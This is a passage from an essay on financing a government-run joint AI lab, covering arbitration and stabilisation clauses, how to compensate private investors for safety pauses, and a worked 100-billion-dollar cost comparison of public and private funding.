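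Agreeing to arbitration before the money arrives can persuade investors that governments will not do this. Bauerle Danzman (2016) studied 114 developing countries from 1985 to 2011 and found that investment treaties were associated with more foreign investment in infrastructure, which depends heavily on government contracts. The association was strongest for treaties with strong arbitration provisions and absent for treaties without them. The study found no association with total foreign investment. Countries that sign strong treaties may attract investors for other reasons, and a joint lab's members would mostly be rich countries whose courts investors already trust. But a treaty organisation may be immune from lawsuits in those courts, so arbitration could matter nearly as much to the lab's investors as to investors in developing countries.

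Investors may also ask for a stabilisation clause, which protects a project from later changes in the law. A freezing clause keeps the old rules in force for the project, while an economic equilibrium clause applies the new rules but requires the government to restore the investor's financial position. *Efficient Contracting between Foreign Investors and Host States* (2011) associates freezing clauses with mining and other natural resources, and equilibrium clauses with power and infrastructure. It also lists ways to narrow them, such as excluding certain laws or setting a minimum loss. A joint lab could not accept a freezing clause, because its members may need to tighten safety rules every year. It could accept an equilibrium clause that compensates investors only for losses above 5 per cent of expected income and excludes safety rules binding on every AI developer.

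The obsolescing bargain may also be weaker in AI than in mining, because a lab that keeps replacing worn-out chips soon has to ask investors for money again. Governments do not always end up in the stronger bargaining position. In the IRIS² satellite project, they took on essentially all of the budget increase at the first review, because they wanted the network and the operators could still leave. Investors in a joint lab should worry most about it becoming profitable enough to do without them, as the Bank for International Settlements could do without its private shareholders by 2000.

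### Paying for a safety pause

Investors could accept a rule that stops governments from cutting the rent to save money. The governments' right to stop training or withhold a model for safety reasons is harder to price, because they must be free to use it at any time and each use would cost investors money.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests how long a routine pause might last. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Under the plan, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could separately block training,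 internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

An investment that returns 3.06 times the original sum in eight years earns 15 per cent a year. If the same payment arrives 90 days late, the annual return falls to about 14.5 per cent, and if it arrives two years late, to about 11.8 per cent. A waiting period that recurs with each new AI model could cause a longer total delay than a single wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's proposal into a model of AI progress and found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about 126 days in all. The effect is fairly small because research continues with the previous AI model. The same delay to the investor's payment would reduce the annual return to 14.3 per cent.

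These figures assume that the lab earns as much after a delay as it would have without one. That may be roughly true if the law requires the delay, because rivals would have to wait too. If only the joint lab stops, customers can leave. An investor whose payment arrives two years late and is half the expected size earns only 4.3 per cent a year. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes pausing work on the next model, which affects future income, from withdrawing a model already on the market, which cuts off customers' payments at once.

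Shareholders in companies already accept some of these losses without compensation. In April, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic was withholding a powerful model, Claude Mythos, from the public while reportedly preparing to list its shares. Nolan thought withholding it could pay off in the long run. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between then and the November listing. On 30 November, within two weeks of the listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

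Anthropic's shareholders have reason to be patient, because a reputation for caution may bring more customers and shareholders receive their full share of the gain. Investors with capped returns have much less to gain, so they would press harder for one of three arrangements.

If the governments pay no compensation for stopping the lab, investors will estimate how often it will be stopped and demand a higher return from the outset. This leaves the governments free to stop the lab but makes the capital expensive, because investors will guess high when nobody has run such a lab before. A few very long pauses could also ruin the investors.

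**Continued availability payments** protect the owners of data centres, but some chips would sit idle. During a wait like Amodei's, though, the lab could use many of the chips for safety tests and for serving customers with older models. The payments cannot compensate people who have invested in the research, who have no facility to keep available.

Under an agreed allowance, the governments may delay the lab for a set number of days, say 180 over the life of the investment, without owing anything. Each further day of delay increases the sum due to investors. The table applies this to an investment of 10 billion dollars that would have paid out 30.6 billion after eight years.

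| Delay | Yearly return without compensation | Extra payout that would restore 15% | Extra payout after a 180-day allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14.5% | $1.1 billion | none |
| 126 days | 14.3% | $1.5 billion | none |
| 2 years | 11.8% | $9.9 billion | $7.2 billion |

Investors who expect the governments to use all 180 days of the allowance will ask for 3.28 times their money instead of 3.06. But the governments agree to this cost before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so when they later have to decide whether to stop, the first 180 days add no further cost. If they instead owed full compensation from the first day, every pause would cost them more, and a minister who doubted the safety evidence would have a financial reason to let training continue. The extra payout has to come from the lab's surplus. Otherwise, a pause that ended in closure would leave the governments paying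 investors for profits that never existed.

The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a safety pause, because a government short of money could stop paying for training and claim it was doing so for safety. An independent panel could decide, provided that its ruling affected only the money. The governments could stop the lab whenever they chose, and the panel would decide afterwards whether the days counted towards the allowance.

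A permanent ban needs its own rule, because an allowance measured in days would not cover it. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. A law like that could close a joint lab that depended on American members or chips. Investors would ask for a termination payment, a sum fixed in advance that the governments owe if they cancel the project.

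### A 100-billion-dollar example

Suppose a group of governments founds a lab that needs 100 billion dollars. The governments pay 45 billion for research from their budgets and hold all the votes. A separate company raises 55 billion for data centres, with 35 billion from lenders at 6 per cent a year and 20 billion from shareholders who expect 12 per cent. The rates are assumptions. So is the life of the centres, which are worth nothing after five years. (Buildings and power lines last longer, so this overstates the cost somewhat.)

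The lab pays the company an equal fee at the end of each year, in addition to running costs. The yearly payment that repays a sum *S* over *n* years at a rate *r* is

*S* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

By this calculation, the lenders would receive 8.3 billion dollars a year and the shareholders 5.5 billion, a total of about 13.9 billion a year, or 69 billion over five years. If the governments borrowed the 55 billion themselves at 4 per cent, they would pay 12.4 billion a year, or about 62 billion in all. Private finance therefore costs 7.5 billion more, which roughly doubles the financing charge from 6.8 billion to 14.3 billion.

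If the company bears the risk of building the centres, the 7.5 billion buys the governments protection against cost overruns. Private finance would be cheaper than building the centres themselves if they would have overspent by more than about 12 per cent. Public projects often overspend by more than that, as Galileo did. But data centres are fairly routine to build, and the governments could also hire a builder at a fixed price and borrow the money themselves.

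It matters more who pays if the lab fails. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it closes after two years. By then, the centres' value has fallen by two fifths from their original cost, to 33 billion dollars, and a hurried sale brings in half of that, 16.5 billion. The table compares government borrowing with two kinds of private contract. In the first, the governments guarantee the fee for all five years, while in the second, the fee stops when the lab closes and the lenders keep the proceeds of the sale. Under the second contract, investors would need a fee of about 15.3 billion a year to earn the same average returns as before.

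| Total cost of the data centres to the governments | Lab runs for five years | Lab closes after two |
|---|---|---|
| Governments borrow | $61.8 billion | $45.3 billion |
| Private money, guaranteed fee | $69.3 billion | $52.8 billion |
| Private money, fee stops on closure | $76.7 billion | $30.7 billion |

(The table leaves out research, which the governments pay for in every case. Under the first two arrangements they receive the proceeds of the sale.)

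A guaranteed fee costs the governments 7.5 billion dollars more than borrowing would, whether or not the lab survives. The investors bear no risk that the lab will fail, so their money is a more expensive form of government borrowing. It might still appeal to a finance minister who wants to keep the debt on another company's books, but statisticians may count a guaranteed fee as public debt anyway.

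When the fee stops on closure, private money works as insurance. If the lab survives, the governments pay 14.9 billion more than if they had borrowed, and if it closes, they save 14.6 billion. Since survival is more likely, the insurance costs about 6 billion on average. A group of large economies could absorb a 15-billion loss without much trouble, so it has little need for this insurance.

This arrangement also gives investors a reason to want influence, because the governments would avoid 46 billion dollars in fees if they closed the lab after two years. Lenders will suspect that the governments might close it to save money, and will ask for a say in the decision, which the governments most need to keep for themselves. The governments could avoid this by promising a termination payment if they closed the lab for safety reasons, and nothing if they closed it because its research had failed.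 After two years, the payment would cover the 22.2 billion dollars still owed to lenders on the original terms and the 13.3 billion owed to shareholders. The two reasons for closing may be hard to separate in practice, because a lab with disappointing models may also have worrying test results, and each side would cite the reason that favoured it financially.

If the lab succeeds, the governments do well under any of these contracts. Suppose the lab earns 200 billion dollars over five years after paying for research and running costs. Under the original fee, the data-centre company receives 69 billion and the governments keep 131 billion. The company's shareholders get 27.7 billion on their 20 billion investment. If they had bought ordinary shares in the lab instead, they would own 31 per cent of it and receive 49 billion after lenders were paid. Investors who expect success will therefore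 prefer the shares, and those who accept the fixed fee will mostly be pension funds and insurers looking for steady income.

A pause in training can hurt the company, which owns the lab's chips, out of proportion to its length, because lenders are paid before shareholders. If the governments stop training for 90 days and keep paying the fee, the pause costs them 3.4 billion dollars, less the value of any use they make of the chips. If they also stop paying the fee, the shareholders bear the whole loss. Their income that year falls from 5.5 billion to 2.1 billion dollars, and if the pause comes in the third year, their five-year return drops from 12 to about 7 per cent. An unpaid pause of more than 146 days in a year would leave the company unable to pay its lenders in full, so a fairly modest safety measure could bankrupt it. The governments would therefore almost have to keep paying the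 fee during a pause, or at least enough to cover the lenders.

The governments could instead offer the shareholders a small payment if the lab succeeds. If the governments guarantee a fee that gives the shareholders 8 per cent a year, they save about 2.7 billion dollars over five years. With a 70 per cent chance of success, the shareholders would need a payment of 4.9 billion at the end of the fifth year to earn 12 per cent a year on average. That is less than 4 per cent of the governments' surplus. The payment would also give the shareholders a weak reason to oppose pauses, since a 90-day delay would reduce its value by about 140 million. Research investors who received most of their return this way would lose much more from the same delay.
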